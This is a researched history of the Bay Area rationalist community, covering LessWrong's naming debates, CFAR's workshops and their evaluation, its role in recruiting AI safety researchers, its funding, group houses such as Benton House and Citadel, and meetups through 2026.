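# The Bay Area rationalist community: CFAR, group houses, meetups and Secular Solstice

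## How "rationalist" came to name a community in Berkeley, 2006 to 2012

The Bay Area rationalist community grew out of the blog LessWrong and is most concentrated in Berkeley, California. Its members share houses, run meetups, gather each winter for the Secular Solstice (a ceremony of songs and speeches), and teach or attend reasoning workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan writes that many members expect advanced AI soon, and expect it to end in human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent that. Brennan is a member and interviewed people who knew the community in its first years.

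Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. The community's shared reading is the Sequences, his series of essays on reasoning, which runs to nearly 2,400 pages according to the student newspaper M-A Chronicle. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that set out to build an AI. By 2003 he had concluded that getting a smarter-than-human AI to share human values was a problem in its own right. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its field is now called AI safety, which is work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. The rationalists overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most useful ways of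 doing good.

In philosophy, "rationalist" has an older meaning. Rationalists such as Descartes, Leibniz and Spinoza held that reason alone can yield knowledge of the world, while empiricists such as Locke and Hume traced that knowledge to experience. Most LessWrong readers would side with the empiricists. They use "rationalist" to mean someone who tries to catch the mistakes that human minds make and to believe what the evidence supports. Over the years, they also increasingly used it for anyone who belonged to the group.

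### From Bayesians to rationalists

The usual account of the community's origin, which Asterisk's *Rat Traps* repeats, begins in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases that started in 2006. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were among its writers. Its readers first went by "Bayesians", meaning people who hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky titled his call for a local gathering *Bay Area Bayesians Unite*, and he closed *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae* (2008), the invitation to the dinner that followed, with "Long live the Bayesian Conspiracy!"

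"Rationalist" became the prevailing term in the spring of 2009. In March and April, soon after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky wrote *The Craft and the Community*, a series on how people might build groups that get better at reasoning. A rationalist in these essays is still mainly someone who practises a skill, and he complained that rationalists train less systematically than a first-dan black belt trains in hitting people. But he was already thinking of rationalists as a group. "Selecting Rationalist Groups" came out on 2 April, and on 16 April he offered nine possible causes of the gender imbalance in "rationalist" communities.

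Eight days later, a member posting as badger asked in *What's in a name?* (2009) what the site's members should call themselves. Badger noted that "rationalist" was already the most common word, though it might presume they were something they were not. Readers proposed "aspiring rationalist", "optimizer", "evidentialist", "Less Wrong reader" and "cartographer", the last from the idea that beliefs are a map one keeps correcting. "Bayesian" was an obvious candidate, but a perfect Bayesian would have to keep a probability for every hypothesis and update all of them at each new observation, which no brain or computer could do for the real world because there are far too many hypotheses. "Nothing made of quarks can be Bayesian," one commenter wrote. Another thought that most of the site's posts would work just as well if they had been written by frequentist statisticians, the Bayesians' traditional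 opponents.

*My concerns about the term 'rationalist'* (2009) found that by early June a search for "rationalist" on the site returned exactly 1,000 hits. The post favored having no label at all. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham had recently argued that people discuss a topic less reasonably once they have made a label connected with it part of their identity, and the post applied his argument to "rationalist". The word was also bad publicity. One reader reported that every use of it summoned "the ghost of the hated Ayn Rand", the novelist who made reason and self-interest the basis of her philosophy. Someone else had already changed "the male rationalist" to "the men here" in the title of a post on finding a partner.

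A defender of the word replied that Christians and communists commit themselves to conclusions, while a rationalist commits only to a procedure for reaching them and so has less to protect. The better argument was the response that a belief about which procedure works is also a belief about the world, and people can cling to it like any other. The site's readers also clearly shared more than a procedure, since few of them were outspoken evangelicals. The defender partly conceded the point, saying it would be easy for the word to become shorthand for "atheist male computer programmer using bayesian rules".

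The complaints continued in *Can we stop using the word rationalism*, where a member described a friend who said he hated rationalism "with a passion". The member could not work out which of five possible meanings the friend hated. These complaints made little difference. One commenter in badger's thread had predicted this, saying that groups do not get their names by vote and that if people used "rationalist" a lot, it might become the name.

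### Why the Bay Area

Unlike Hanson, who had fellow economists to talk to at George Mason University in Virginia, Yudkowsky had no university post. He lived in Silicon Valley and asked whether any of the blog's 2,000 or so daily visitors lived nearby. He promised to look for a place if 30 people answered his poll, and at least 52 did. Readers immediately asked for the same thing in Boston, Ohio and North Carolina. One recommended Austin, Texas, as a much more affordable place similar to the Bay Area, but the community did not move there.

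The dinner took place on 21 February 2008 at a Sichuan restaurant in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Fifteen people had said they would definitely come and 27 that they might. By autumn a reader, Robin Gane-McCalla, was planning regular meetups, including one in Menlo Park on 17 November. The meetups then became more closely tied to the Singularity Institute. A July meetup in Santa Clara, probably in 2009 and announced in *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*, featured Hanson, Michael Vassar of the institute and the institute's summer interns. By June 2010 the venue was "the SIAI house" at 3755 Benton Street in Santa Clara, where the institute lodged its Visiting Fellows. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, agreed to one reader's request to ship his robot to the airport and have somebody drive it to the party.

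So the institute supplied a building, a stream of young visitors and a reason to come. Technology jobs probably helped draw people too, though there is little direct evidence. A reader had offered his company's offices in Foster City for the first meetup, and one resident of the Benton Street house recalled getting a first programming job while living there. There is more evidence that people came because of other people. The visitor who wrote *Berkeley visit report* stayed in a studio that one member had vacated for the visit, ate the groceries of the mathematician who organised the Berkeley meetup, and went with him to a housewarming in San Francisco. By the end of the trip the two were friends and writing companions.

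### Benton House

Brennan calls Benton House the first rationalist group house, a home where several community members live and often host events and visitors. Its purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists. Residents mostly remember domestic life there. One learned to drive and played calibration games, in which players state how confident they are in their answers and then check whether they are right that often. The house also had its own version of the quiz show Family Feud. Another resident wrote LessWrong posts, started a novel, helped someone immigrate "and once scrambled like thirty eggs in a wok".

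Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and out of work. He told Brennan that he would wake up tired and remind himself that the lightcone, roughly everything in the future that people alive now could still affect, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. This worked for a time, and he became less depressed and learned useful skills, but he thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out.

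These memories were recounted long afterwards, and Brennan chose the house as an example of a demanding group that turned out well, in contrast to others that did not. One interviewee believed that the early community had looked after struggling members better than the later one, perhaps because it was small. Brennan was not sure, and knew of early failures as well as successes. Brennan also describes Yudkowsky as distant from community-building from Benton House onward. That may be right about the houses, but it is less true of the meetups. Yudkowsky called the first one himself, after eating at the restaurant to check the food.

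In November 2010, Jasen announced in *Bye Bye Benton* that the house would hold a last party on the 13th. The Visiting Fellows Program, which he helped to run, was moving to "a larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". A reader who hoped to visit the following January asked in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* whether the place still existed, and someone explained that the programme was in temporary quarters. The institute's search for more room brought its fellows to Berkeley, where its next experiments took place.

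### The summer of 2011

The people who ran those experiments had already explained why they wanted to teach reasoning. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people have to think a little more clearly than usual to see the point of some causes, and that his own institute was an extreme case. After years of getting nowhere, he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". The journalist Jennifer Kahn gave the same account in the New York Times in 2016, in a passage that Issa Rice quotes in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. She wrote that Yudkowsky found people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and that in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome that. Kahn was looking back, but Yudkowsky had stated the motive before CFAR existed.

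Yudkowsky did not expect everyone he taught to share his cause, and wrote that this was fine. Many came instead for friends, more willpower, or a summer among clever people. Blume believed in the cause, but he was also lonely and needed a job.

In March 2011 Jasen announced a ten-week *Rationality Boot Camp*, with room, board and airfare paid. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, exercise and attend classes together. They would learn to draw, to notice details they had been missing, and practise "Rejection Therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. The organisers would give different people different exercises and compare the results to find out which training worked. At the end some of the group would go to Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert.

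Readers liked the idea but doubted the length. One commenter, Vaniver, calculated that army hours would add up to 660 hours of training and asked how the organisers would fill them. He advised starting with a week, arguing that complex systems that work grow out of simple ones that work. Another reader had a job and could not give up a summer, and a third had been excited but was getting married in July.

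The one-week version came about because the lease on the Boot Camp house included a free week at the start. In *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), Salamon invited readers to use it, from 28 May to 4 June. She taught the camp with Luke Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The Singularity Institute paid for some of the travel and everything else because, Salamon wrote, it needed more rational and effective people to reduce existential risk by doing the research, funding it or using their influence. With about a month's notice, 112 people applied for just over 20 places. One applicant wondered how to describe the week to his parents without making it sound like a cult, and another reader suggested "Summer program at an AI think-tank."

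In an anonymous exit survey, participants rated how glad they were to have come to the minicamp at 9.3 out of ten on average, with a median of ten. The organisers reprinted the results in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). One participant wrote that it was like two years of college in a week. Academian, a member who had been to about three workshops a year for a decade, argued in *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke* that reports like these were good evidence of success even without hard data.

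A commenter took this apart with the community's own tools. Let A be the claim that people enjoyed the camp and felt transformed, and B the claim that it had lasting effects one could measure, on their judgement or their success in life. Bayes' rule says that

P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B) / P(A).

Nearly every self-help camp gets glowing reviews, including many that don't work, so such reviews barely raise the probability that a camp works. The commenter suggested searching for testimonials from Christian retreats. Academian answered that he had meant all along that the minicamp worked, since he and others could see that he was working harder. This was his own account, and he was teaching at the Boot Camp within a week of the minicamp's end.

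John Faben, a participant who was much harder to please, wrote the fullest account of the Boot Camp's opening. *The first four days* (Faben, 2011) describes classes that began on Wednesday 8 June, in a house he shared with ten others. The session on "non-violent communication" set off what he called his woo detector. For Rejection Therapy, he asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three shops. He found this fun and probably useless, and disliked seeing others beg for money on the streets of Berkeley. When Muehlhauser had the class try to hold eye contact for fifteen minutes, Faben looked away five times.

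Salamon's classes were closer to the Sequences. In one game, everybody guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, explained their reasoning and then guessed again, to feel what it is like to change one's mind by the right amount. Faben learned that he changed his guesses too little. He noted that nobody kept proper records, despite the promise of A/B tests. In another game, pairs defended their guesses in a heated debate so that they would recognise the feeling of arguing for a belief they had no good reason to hold. He and his partner couldn't manage it, because neither could pretend to care about something they could look up in seconds. He most valued an exercise in giving the actual causes of a belief instead of a case for it.

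Salamon replied under Faben's post, asking him to try the exercises wholeheartedly before judging them. She also told him the purpose of the summer: "we're doing RBC mostly to learn how to run such programs". Faben expected to enjoy himself but was not yet convinced that he would learn much from the classes.

While the Boot Camp was still running, the organisers set up a legal body for the work. According to Rice's timeline, they drew up its articles of incorporation on 18 July 2011 under the name Feynman Foundation. Through the following winter, people called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". It ran three more minicamps between May and July 2012 and became the Center for Applied Rationality on 10 July.

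## CFAR's workshops and the recruitment of AI safety researchers, 2012 to 2020

CFAR's founders included Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch, and they wanted different things from it. Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that she took it on at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they felt less alienated. Galef, its president until the end of 2016, and Smith joined in 2012 to build an organisation that would teach reasoning without favouring any cause. One kind of retreat could serve both aims, and for several years CFAR mostly ran those retreats.

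At CFAR's mainline workshop, about 25 to 30 guests spent four and a half days with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Small classes alternated with long stretches in which guests worked on problems from their own lives. CFAR handed out digital flashcards of names and faces to help people make friends, which many guests told Salamon they had not managed to do since college. The fee was $3,900. A good part of the workshop revenue came from effective altruists. Salamon thinks they objected less to the price because they had heard the workshop would make them better at doing good.

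The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists seven mainline workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014. By Salamon's count, about 1,900 guests have attended CFAR programmes of four and a half days or longer, or roughly 60 to 75 retreats at 25 to 32 guests each. These include summer camps and courses for AI researchers.

### Three techniques

Participants wrote a "bugs list" of things they wanted to fix in their lives and tried CFAR's techniques on them. Alumni often mention three of these techniques when they talk about their careers.

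A trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an intention to an event. Someone picks a thing they keep failing to do, finds a concrete event that happens just before the right moment to do it, and chooses a first action small enough to take on the spot. They then mentally rehearse the pair until the event brings the action to mind. For example, a person who keeps forgetting to return library books might plan to look at the shelf where the books are whenever they touch the front door handle.

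In goal factoring, a person picks something they already do and lists everything they get out of it, including anything embarrassing, and everything they dislike about it. They look for another way to reach each goal, then imagine living with the new plan. If the plan still feels like a loss, the list is probably missing a goal. For example, a man who has come to dread his Saturday football team plays for the exercise and to see two old friends, so he could go running and invite the friends to dinner. If imagining that plan leaves him deflated, he may realize that he also likes to compete and should join a table tennis club.

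Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind on the main question if it turned out to be wrong. They compare cruxes until they find one that matters to both and that they disagree about, and then they investigate that instead. Suppose a woman wants a dog and her partner does not. They find that both positions depend on whether somebody would be home at midday to walk it. She would drop the idea if nobody could, and he would agree to it if somebody could, so they can check their schedules to settle the question.

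### What had changed a year later

CFAR tested its workshops with a small randomised trial in 2012. Participants gained in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the sense that one can handle one's problems. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys urged caution about both gains because the trial had few participants and many outcome measures. Some measures would probably improve by chance, and the gains that appeared would look larger than they were.

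Dan Keys was a research associate at CFAR, and his own study was bigger but had no control group. A control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, which he judged too expensive. Instead he surveyed 196 people shortly before workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015, and surveyed them again about a year later. The second time, 135 answered. He reported each change as an effect size:

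d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before.

An improvement of d = 0.36 would move someone from the 50th to the 64th percentile of the group's starting scores.

| Measure | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
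| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | no |
| Growth mindset | 0.07 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

So people felt better about their work, although they did not earn more or work longer. They were also happier with their love lives, apparently because more of them had a partner (67%, up from 58%).

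The two largest effects are the least convincing. CFAR wrote both sets of questions, and its classes taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful. Participants may have just learned which answers were good, and Keys advised putting less weight on these results for that reason. The established scales for happiness and conscientiousness are less open to this problem, and they showed smaller effects.

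He also gave participants four tests of reasoning, the skill one would most hope a rationality workshop would improve. They tested calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), framing (changing one's choice with the format of the question) and the ability to solve a logic puzzle. People do better on questions they have seen before, so Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. He was therefore comparing two small groups of different people. On the first three tests, he could not detect the bias even in the whole sample, so he could not tell whether the workshop had reduced it.

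In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. CFAR had no good evidence that the workshops improved reasoning, though the tests were too weak to rule it out.

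Keys looked hard for other explanations of the gains. People who had benefited might have been more likely to reply, and the first tenth to answer had gained much more than the rest. But when he followed up with the two most recent groups until 88% had replied, their average gain matched that of the whole sample. Aging was another possible explanation, but conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties.

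Keys had less evidence against regression to the mean. People who sign up for a self-improvement retreat when they feel stuck will often feel less stuck a year later whether they go or not. Keys asked five colleagues to rate whether participants tended to arrive at a low point or a high one, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers averaged 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing. These guesses are no substitute for a control group, which would have accounted for the effect.

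### From the workshops to MIRI

In July 2015 CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers, funded by MIRI. From February 2018 the two organisations also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that mixed CFAR-style classes with discussion of AI forecasts, technical problems and possible lines of research. They held eight in 2018 and many more in 2019.

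CFAR published accounts of how its alumni came to work on AI safety. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) described several researchers at MIRI, which had only six research fellows at the time.

Benya Fallenstein had worked with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna. MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but she felt unable to leave her PhD and could not say why. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she used goal factoring in a conversation with a CFAR staff member, worked out what bothered her and saw that she could fix it. She became MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to focus on technical work. Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, joined because she had asked about him, and he thinks he would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years to get involved.

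Jessica Taylor already belonged to the Bay Area community and expected to do machine learning research at Google. At a workshop in January 2015, she spent much of her time thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking to staff and other guests, and decided to work at MIRI. She thought she would probably have ended up there eventually without the workshop, but put the chance that she would not have at 10% to 50%.

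Scott Garrabrant came to the 2015 Summer Fellows Program with a year of graduate school left, undecided between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. He finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. There he led the work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. He guessed that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later.

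All three had some connection to MIRI, its research problems or the community around it before CFAR taught them. By their own estimates, CFAR mostly led them to decide sooner and made an already likely decision somewhat more likely. In a field this small, that could still matter a good deal. Soares believed that if one of these researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team, since it had nobody else to hire. But CFAR chose which stories to publish, and people are not very good at judging what they would have done in different circumstances.

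### The change of focus in December 2016

On 3 December, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would aim to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. She argued that AI safety needed good reasoning more than it needed supporters. She thought nobody yet had opinions about safe AI that were worth copying, so CFAR would teach thinking skills and let people form their own views. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of predictive accuracy. The public workshops would continue, partly because CFAR still needed the revenue.

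Some readers were pleased that CFAR was being open about its goals, while others stopped donating. The fullest objection, in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people worried about AI, and socialised with them too, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the kinds of reasoning that supported that worry. They would never meet people who thought differently and might have taught them something. The lawyer also thought AI safety was an especially bad cause for testing thinking techniques, because for years nobody could tell whether the work was succeeding. The lawyer accepted special seminars for AI researchers but objected to making them CFAR's mission.

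One reply was that a group can coordinate better when all its members know that the others are committed to the same cause. Another commenter, on the original announcement, worried that participants would feel even more pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through. A third had enjoyed a workshop that May, and had been willing to go because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", as the two organizations shared staff and office space.

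Salamon answered on 12 December in the post where the lawyer commented. She wrote that CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, including information that its staff thought misleading or that pointed away from the staff's conclusions. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any view and avoid any method that worked less well once people knew how it worked. But she said CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally. She also admitted that she had "goofed this up historically", above all with Galef and Smith, who had joined to build something cause-neutral. At the end of the year Galef handed the presidency to Salamon and began a spin-off that would take no position on AI.

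These promises covered how staff would treat participants, but the lawyer's main worry was who would attend, and Salamon later came close to agreeing on that point. In 2025 she wrote that she had been frightened about AI risk all the time. She had most wanted to invite back guests who might do good safety work, donate, or help spread the community's culture. She had been too tired to take much interest in people with skills that CFAR lacked, and the alumni community had become narrower as a result. Her account supports the charge that the circle was narrow, but it does not show that the techniques became biased, since using goal factoring, for example, could as easily have led someone to decide against a job at MIRI.

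### The 2017 impact report

In its 2017 impact report, CFAR tried to count the alumni who had an "increase in expected impact" because of its work. Alumni qualified if their current path looked high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. A future career could count if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. For donors, the threshold was $5,000 or a plan to give 5% of their income.

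Of 894 alumni, 159 met the test. Fifteen of them had worked at or with MIRI, and another 19 had worked at other AI or EA organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest group, 32 people, had given money. The second largest, 28 people, were preparing for careers in technical AI safety but had no job in the field and no record of relevant work. Of the 159, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other alumni who answered the survey.

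CFAR's own staff read the answers and decided who qualified, including whether CFAR deserved credit, and nobody outside CFAR checked their decisions. About half the alumni did not fill in the survey, and about a quarter of those who did gave too little detail to judge. CFAR counted these people as unchanged, which would make its total too low, while judging the other answers generously would make it too high. The figure of 159 is best read as the number of people for whom CFAR could plausibly claim to have made a difference.

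The interviews that followed are better evidence of whether CFAR changed its alumni's paths. CFAR asked to interview 29 of its highest-impact alumni and wrote profiles of 22. Two did not reply or did not want a profile, and CFAR left out five more because it did not seem to have affected their paths much. To discourage polite thanks, the interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a good question because the answer more flattering to alumni was that they would have done valuable work anyway.

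Of the 22 people CFAR considered its best cases, twelve worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had marked most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. CFAR may still have helped the twelve choose the field, enter it sooner or do better work in it, and several said it had.

By CFAR's own ratings in the report, the programmes on AI increased impact per participant about 3.3 times as much as mainline workshops did. Selection may explain part of this difference too, because people who apply to a course on AI safety are already more likely to go into AI safety.

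### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and effective altruism, gave CFAR about $3.6 million between 2016 and 2020. A third of this was for student summer programmes, including the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for high school students that began in 2012.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC |
| July 2016 | $1,035,000 | General support, including $120,000 for a pilot summer programme in Europe |
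| May 2017 | $340,000 | European summer programme |
| January 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC and related work |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | General support (exit grant) |

Open Philanthropy had reservations from the start, writing in its explanation of the July 2016 grant that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvements in two years. It named the Summer Fellows Program as a possible exception, which it understood to have been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. CFAR was also short of money because its fundraiser the previous winter had gone badly.

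By 2018 CFAR had largely met its targets for organisational improvement, and Open Philanthropy said it would judge the work mainly by whether CFAR could show that its programmes improved people's careers. Open Philanthropy said it was interested in the workshops because they drew people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. In 2020 it made the exit grant, which was enough for about a year of operations. It continued to fund SPARC, giving it another $700,000 in 2022.

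CFAR skipped its 2018 fundraiser after a misconduct case, and smaller funders helped fill the funding gap. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, gave $150,000 in April 2019, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $260,000 over the rest of that year.

In 2025, Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations to CFAR from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. She published no breakdown by donor, but she had helped run CFAR throughout and had little reason to exaggerate, since she was asking readers to fund a CFAR that no longer recruited for AI safety. If she is right, most of the donations were meant to support AI safety well before December 2016, when CFAR made it the official aim.

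The pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020. In June, an instructor said the staff were taking a sabbatical to read, learn and decide what to do next.

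## Group houses, meetups and the Secular Solstice, 2011 to 2026

Many rationalists lived together for years. Rents in the Bay Area are among the highest in the United States, so people who moved there in their twenties often needed roommates, and many looked for them within the community. In the years after Benton House, a typical group house had three to five residents. Each had a bedroom, alone or with a partner, and everyone shared the rest of the house.

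People shared houses because rents were high, but they had other reasons for choosing each other as housemates. In about 2015, a community member in Berkeley listed the people she especially wanted to live with and invited them to start a house, which became the Bailey. Group houses had suited her less before she moved to the Bay Area. She thought rationalists made better housemates because they were likely to be "interesting and weird in compatible ways". The Bailey had a dog, many whiteboards and an internal currency that she found confusing. Its residents were busy but often ate together, and they talked about anything from gossip to AI.

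By the summer of 2017, Ward Street in Berkeley had four rationalist houses, including the Bailey, and residents wanted to make the area a centre for the community. One landlord had four more houses to let, three of them next to the cluster. The rents listed for three of the four came to about $1,030 to $1,100 a month per bedroom. The Bailey's founder offered to match up people who had no housemates in mind. Ideally, she wanted private homes around a shared central space, with one person mowing all the lawns and one excellent washing machine instead of five bad ones.

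The psychiatrist Scott Alexander advertised the houses on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which many rationalists read. He estimated that the Bay Area scene had a few hundred people and wrote that its social events had come to center on group houses. One member knew of three houses, Nexus, Asgard and Onward, where adults expected to help look after each other's children. She was about to move to Onward with her husband, and expected this help to let him work full-time and her part-time without paying for day care.

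Not every rationalist in the Bay Area lived in a group house or wanted to. One, who knew only two rationalists with roommates, was surprised to hear group houses described as normal and thought that living only with fellow members "smells of cultism". Another was surprised that anyone could have missed them, since much of their own circle lived in group houses in Berkeley and Oakland.

Sharing a house also required people to trust each other with money. The founders of the Kernel Project thought Berkeley was the wrong place for the community and tried to build an alternative in Manchester, England. The owner of a house there later complained that residents had left without notice, owing about £3,000 in rent and bills, and said the project was doomed. Another member replied that the amounts were in dispute.

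### REACH and the newcomers

When most parties and dinners happen in private homes, people invite those they already know. Alexander had warned his readers that some newcomers found the Berkeley community disappointing and hard to get into. A software developer who lived in group houses there saw this often, because she answered enquiries from people moving to the area. She could send them a list of public meetups, but she had to explain that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, and that she couldn't invite them to other people's homes. She offered to meet them so she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted, and she usually didn't hear from them again.

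In February 2018 she started a weekly effective altruism meetup at CFAR's office, where guests had to get through a sometimes-locked gate, a locked door and a locked elevator. The next month she rented the ground floor of Event Horizon, a Berkeley group house, and opened it as the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH). The space had once housed CFAR's and MIRI's office, and later a café where rationalists held meetups.

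People could work at REACH during the day and attend three to six events a week. The effective altruism meetups drew 10 to 25 people, and game days drew closer to 40. A launch party for the new version of LessWrong drew at least 100 guests and spread upstairs into Event Horizon. REACH also had two guest rooms for visitors who did not yet know anyone in Berkeley. The rooms were occupied about a quarter of the time in March and at least three-quarters of the time in May.

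REACH was short of money from the start. The founder paid the first two months' rent herself, at $4,500 a month, and spent about $1,000 more on setting up. One funder turned her down because REACH had no track record and no clear measure of success, and another at least partly because it was not yet a registered charity. Supporters then pledged $2,500 a month online, which, together with payments from overnight guests, barely covered the rent. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000 and wanted a decision on a year's lease by July. Donors covered that month's shortfall, but the founder had already taken a part-time job to pay her own bills, which left her less time to run REACH.

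She was convinced that REACH had led to many conversations and friendships that would not otherwise have happened. The guest rooms and the busy calendar suggest that people wanted somewhere like it. But REACH did not solve the problem for good. *Index of Rationalist Groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024), last updated in January 2025, opens with the statement that the community "has an entry problem!" Many groups on older lists were no longer active, the last central index had disappeared, and members had moved their conversations to private Discord and Slack channels. Newcomers could try Taco Tuesday or the Thursday dinners at a few Berkeley restaurants, which worked more or less like the first meetup in 2008.

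### Citadel and the Future of Life Institute

CFAR reported in its 2017 case studies that a group house in Boston helped to launch an AI safety organisation, and cited this as an example of its own influence.

Boston rationalists were already holding monthly meetups in 2010. They became more active over the next three years, as many attended CFAR workshops and got to know people in the Bay Area. In 2013 Jim Babcock and several others moved into a house they called Citadel, modelled on group houses they had seen in California and New York. They practised rationality techniques there, put up visitors and discussed what they considered humanity's most important problems. Many residents cared deeply about reducing existential risk.

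Victoria Krakovna, a founding resident, had attended a minicamp, an early stage of CFAR's work, in the summer of 2011, shortly before she moved to Boston for a PhD. She had not given AI safety much thought before then. She joined the Boston community through people she had met that summer, and conversations there helped persuade her to take AI risk more seriously.

In the autumn of 2013 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the physicist Max Tegmark visited Citadel, where Krakovna met them. Tallinn, Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark had all attended a CFAR workshop that March. These three, Krakovna and the physicist Anthony Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 to reduce existential risks, especially from AI. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did much of the early work. Citadel was one of their bases, but some volunteers came from universities and effective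 altruism groups.

In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI safety researchers together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. Elon Musk afterwards gave $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders at the conference and eventually joined its safety team.

The account names residents and visitors and dates their meetings, so the house's practical role is fairly well supported. It is harder to know what would have happened without it. Babcock guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013, and that the Boston community would have been much less able to help FLI. Krakovna guessed that without the community FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and that there might have been no conference in January 2015. But she thought some of the founders would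 most likely have started another project on existential risk. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a conference in 2011 and already wanted to do more about existential risk when they met the Boston group. Citadel probably had more effect on how and when FLI began than on whether its founders did something about these risks.

The house made a clearer difference to Krakovna, who became interested in AI safety after joining the community. Most of the MIRI recruits whom CFAR profiled had already been close to the field.

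### Meetups in other cities

Outside the Bay Area, a meetup is usually a few hours of conversation in a public place. In May 2026 the Chicago group met from 5:30 to 10 on a Saturday evening on the mezzanine of a gym, because a member named Todd owned it. *May Social Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed no programme beyond hanging out and said guests could bring board games. The Munich group planned a whole day in a museum café that spring, with some optional activities, according to *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026).

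Both belonged to a series run through Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's successor to Slate Star Codex. Twice a year, readers volunteer to host a gathering and send in a time, a place and a way to recognise them. Skyler, a volunteer coordinator called the Meetups Czar, organises each round with help from the LessWrong team. The autumn list, *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), covered more than 180 cities and included the line "If you're reading this, you're invited."

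Many hosts need only a table and a sign. In *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), the organiser in Geelong, Australia, planned to meet in a café, wearing a blue shirt, and the organiser on the Gold Coast chose a picnic table. The Hobart host hoped to combine the meetup with a local effective altruism group that had grown out of an earlier round of meetups.

The LessWrong census gives some idea of how many of the site's users take part in person. The newest results listed in LessWrong's *Surveys* are for 2024, although another census closed in January 2026.

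| 2024 LessWrong census | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Live in the United States | 49% |
| Live with roommates | 19% |
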